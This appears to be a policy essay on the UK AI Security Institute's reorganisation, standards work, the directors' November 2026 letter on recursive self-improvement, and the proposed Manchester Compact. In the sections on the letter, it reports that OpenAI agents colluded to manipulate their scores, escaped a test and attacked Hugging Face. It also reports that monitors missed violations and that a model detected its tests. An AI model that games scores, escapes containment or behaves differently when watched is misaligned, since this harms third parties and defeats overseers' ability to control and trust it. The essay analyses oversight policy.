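Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department, moving DSIT's work to several other departments. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, set out the changes in a written statement on 21 July (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, Civil Service World).

Sources differ on where the institute now sits in government. At the end of November, the web page on which the institute posted the letter by de Zoete and Burnikell still placed the institute in DSIT. Other sources put it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that houses 10 Downing Street and the officials who directly serve the prime minister and cabinet. The official fact sheet, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), states that responsibility for the institute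 moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. It does not place the institute in the new office, which contains the AI Taskforce. Ollie Ilott, a director general in the civil service, leads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

The institute moved along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. Markson quotes Smith as saying the changes reflected "the urgency of delivering that transformation"; the government did not justify the move on security grounds. The Cabinet Office is therefore responsible both for getting civil servants to use AI and for the body that looks for AI's dangers. DSIT had the same conflict when it signed its agreement with Anthropic. Being closer to the prime minister gives the institute's warnings a better chance of being heard, but a bad test result could now embarrass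 the department that employs the testers.

The reorganisation also affected the subjects that Kyle had excluded. The Office for Equality and Opportunity left the Cabinet Office just as the institute arrived, and moved to the ministry responsible for housing and local government. Policy on online safety and disinformation went to the culture department. Equality policy and AI testing had already been in separate departments before July, and ministers did not use the reorganisation to bring them together.

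It is also less obvious which MPs should hold the institute to account. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting in July and wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to ask for "urgent arrangements", complaining that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The upheaval in government may explain the delay. The committee has since changed its name to match the new business department, whose work it examines. Although the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, institute staff gave evidence to the committee in October.

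### Narayan's speech and technical standards

Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. Ministers for AI had not needed one when a technology secretary was responsible for the subject. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the institute would take "a significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards.

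A technical standard for AI might specify how to test whether a model can help with a cyber-attack, how much computing power to allow it and what to report. Without a standard, two laboratories can test the same model and get different results because they used different methods. That afternoon, the institute published a first list of areas where it wanted progress. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described the list as technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models.

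Standards suit a body without legal powers because companies and foreign governments may adopt a good method voluntarily. They also give the institute influence over tests that others run. But nobody has to follow these standards, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to do so.

Narayan compared the institute's task to that of the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The state then appointed four inspectors to cover thousands of mills. The comparison shows why governments need experts, but it fits the institute badly because Britain has hired inspectors for frontier AI without first passing a law for them to enforce.

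He did not rule one out, saying the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He listed its action on new social harms, including a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and a planned ban on social media for under-16s. Ministers were therefore still dealing with social harms, through bans and through Lisa Nandy, the secretary of state with whom Narayan said he was working closely. They gave the institute the technical work on frontier models.

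### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about companies using AI to build better AI. This could eventually lead to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that significant harm could follow.

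ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, summarises the evidence in the letter. Some of it concerns how much research the companies have handed over. OpenAI reported that for each day one of its researchers worked, AI agents did almost six eight-hour days of work under that person's direction, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents finished nearly half of these research tasks, each lasting several hours, without human help. Anthropic reported that AI models led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated from companies' internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

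Most of these figures come from the companies or depend on their data. A company can decide what counts as a model "leading" a project, and one that hopes to attract investors may like the idea that its technology is speeding up its own research. But if Anthropic used the same definition throughout, a generous definition alone can't explain a rise from below 1% to 26% in nine months.

The rest of the evidence concerns supervision. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged around 100,000 records of their work, and people reviewed about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. A company could check more, but hiring a few extra reviewers would not be enough.

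The directors also gave reasons to doubt the automated monitors. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known violations, but 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning made bad behaviour look justified. If so, giving monitors this reasoning, a method on which companies rely, could make supervision worse. In the institute's own tests, the same model detected in 85% of runs that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

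Finally, the letter described a real failure. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is stronger evidence than any of the percentages, because the attack hit a real company and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it.

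AISI's *Technical primer*, written for general readers and published the day after the letter's date, is more cautious. It notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also connects the subject to security in the government's sense, because models that can help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons would arrive sooner if AI research accelerated, perhaps before anyone had tested safeguards against them. By that argument, a body responsible only for weapons and crime would still have to study how fast AI is improving itself, though not necessarily whether people can switch it off, which the directors also studied.

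### Four principles and a planned compact

The next day, Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and had the institute publish the letter that afternoon. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, so the letter was not the only source of his concern.

He announced that Britain would put AI at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He wants the members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, based on four principles that the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails. The table lists them beside the closest of the ten gaps in British regulation that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had identified on 18 November.

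| What Burnham wants countries to agree | What the committee found missing in Britain |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | A power to stop dangerous systems, and controls on how companies train and use models internally |
| Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly | Mandatory incident reporting, and safety evidence before release |
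| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Statutory powers for access to models, and independent verification of safety claims |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |

Burnham was asking other countries to agree to things that Britain had not yet required at home. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because a country that acts alone may lose access to models, whereas under a common rule companies could not turn to a more lenient country. But other governments may reasonably ask why Britain has not imposed these requirements first.

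Burnham also offered the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, and its help to companies that want independent evaluation. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, it will publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

The offer to other countries extended an existing policy. In April, under the previous prime minister, the technology secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model that month (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

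The US government will be the hardest to persuade. In September Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, ABC News reported. Kyle may have chosen the institute's name in 2025 partly to suit the US government, but Burnham was now willing to disagree with it. He also brought back the word dropped from the institute's name, describing the compact as an agreement "on AI safety".

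The AI Security Institute, as Kyle had renamed it, was now the government's main authority on loss of control, a danger that his press release had not mentioned. Loss of control had been one topic among several in 2025, but by the end of November 2026 it was the first of the prime minister's four principles.

Bias was not among them. The fourth principle could include it, since AI that treats people unfairly is not a force for good, but the government explained it by referring to science, medicine and bad actors. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had already warned ministers of "real damage" to people's right to equality, citing systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also found that many regulators had some responsibility for AI but no single body co-ordinated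 them.

The omission is only weak evidence of hostility to work on bias. Any list of four items will leave out a great deal, and this one also omits jobs. It would also be harder to persuade the Trump administration to accept an agreement that includes bias, given its record on the subject.

### Testing without statutory powers

All of this depends on companies giving the institute access to their models. Onwurah asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. She also asked what duties companies had to report such incidents. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack shows that willingness to cooperate is not enough, because companies can't report attacks they don't detect.

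That autumn, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this with Burnham in the Commons. In the answer quoted by AJ Bell, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help reduce them. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Neither statement explained why the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

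The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in October. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. MPs immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from the institute and senior officials. Five weeks later the committee's report concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than "our ability to manage the risks". The institute's directors told Burnham much the same before the end of the month.

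Between the hearing and the report, The House, a magazine about Parliament, asked whether the institute was "still fit for purpose". In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. The institute's access depends on good relations with companies it might one day have to regulate. If it publicly asked for power over them, they might cooperate less before Parliament had passed any law.

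Ministers have defended the present arrangement. In April, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, Narayan repeated the government's position that AI should be regulated at the point of use, and added that the institute's job was to build up evidence for government decisions. In the June Lords debate, a peer wanted a statutory power to delay launches. A minister told the House that the institute had been one of the few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

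The argument for regulating AI at the point of use is sound for a tool that ranks job applicants, because a regulator can examine the employer who uses it. It barely applies to agents that attacked another company while their developer was still testing them, because they were not yet in ordinary use and no British regulator supervises an American company's internal tests.

The business secretary's fear of losing access to foreign technology is a stronger argument. If Anthropic held back its model because the White House asked it to, a British law would have made it choose between the two governments, and it would probably have obeyed the American one. A statutory power would work better against a company that was merely reluctant, or one that did much of its business in Britain.

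The letter makes the choice between the two policies harder. According to ai-monitor, the directors warned that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any public body sees them. Both policies usually involve testing a model shortly before release, whether by agreement or by law, which is too late to catch what it does in those months. The committee's proposal to control how companies train and use models internally would address this more directly, but it would be the hardest for Britain to enforce abroad.

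### A new name, faster AI or a new prime minister

The institute rose mostly because AI advanced faster. Foreign governments became interested after it tested Mythos in April 2026, MPs after the attack in July, and Burnham after warnings about AI self-improvement in November. The institute could have done all this work under its old name, since its founding plan already included loss of control.

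The new prime minister Andy Burnham's own preferences explain less than the dates suggest. Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, shortly before Burnham took office, that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Four months later, The Straits Times reported, Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July. His decisions determined the form of the response, since another prime minister might have left the institute in a technology department or kept its letter private. But he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July, before he made AI control a priority, and the stated reason was AI adoption.

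The renaming may have helped in ways that are hard to observe. Treasury officials may find it easier to fund a security institute than a safety institute, and the Budget grouped AI testing with cyber defence. But by November an AI-assisted attack had disabled services at the Department for Work and Pensions, so the government would have wanted to spend on cyber defence whatever the institute was called. The new name also did not protect the institute's access to American models when the White House wanted them held back.

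The renaming's influence is easier to see in the continued exclusion of bias as a subject of the institute's work. That exclusion has lasted even though the institute has had a new parent department, new ministers and a prime minister who speaks freely of AI safety since February 2025. It has also lasted while the government widened its public account of AI's dangers to include loss of control.
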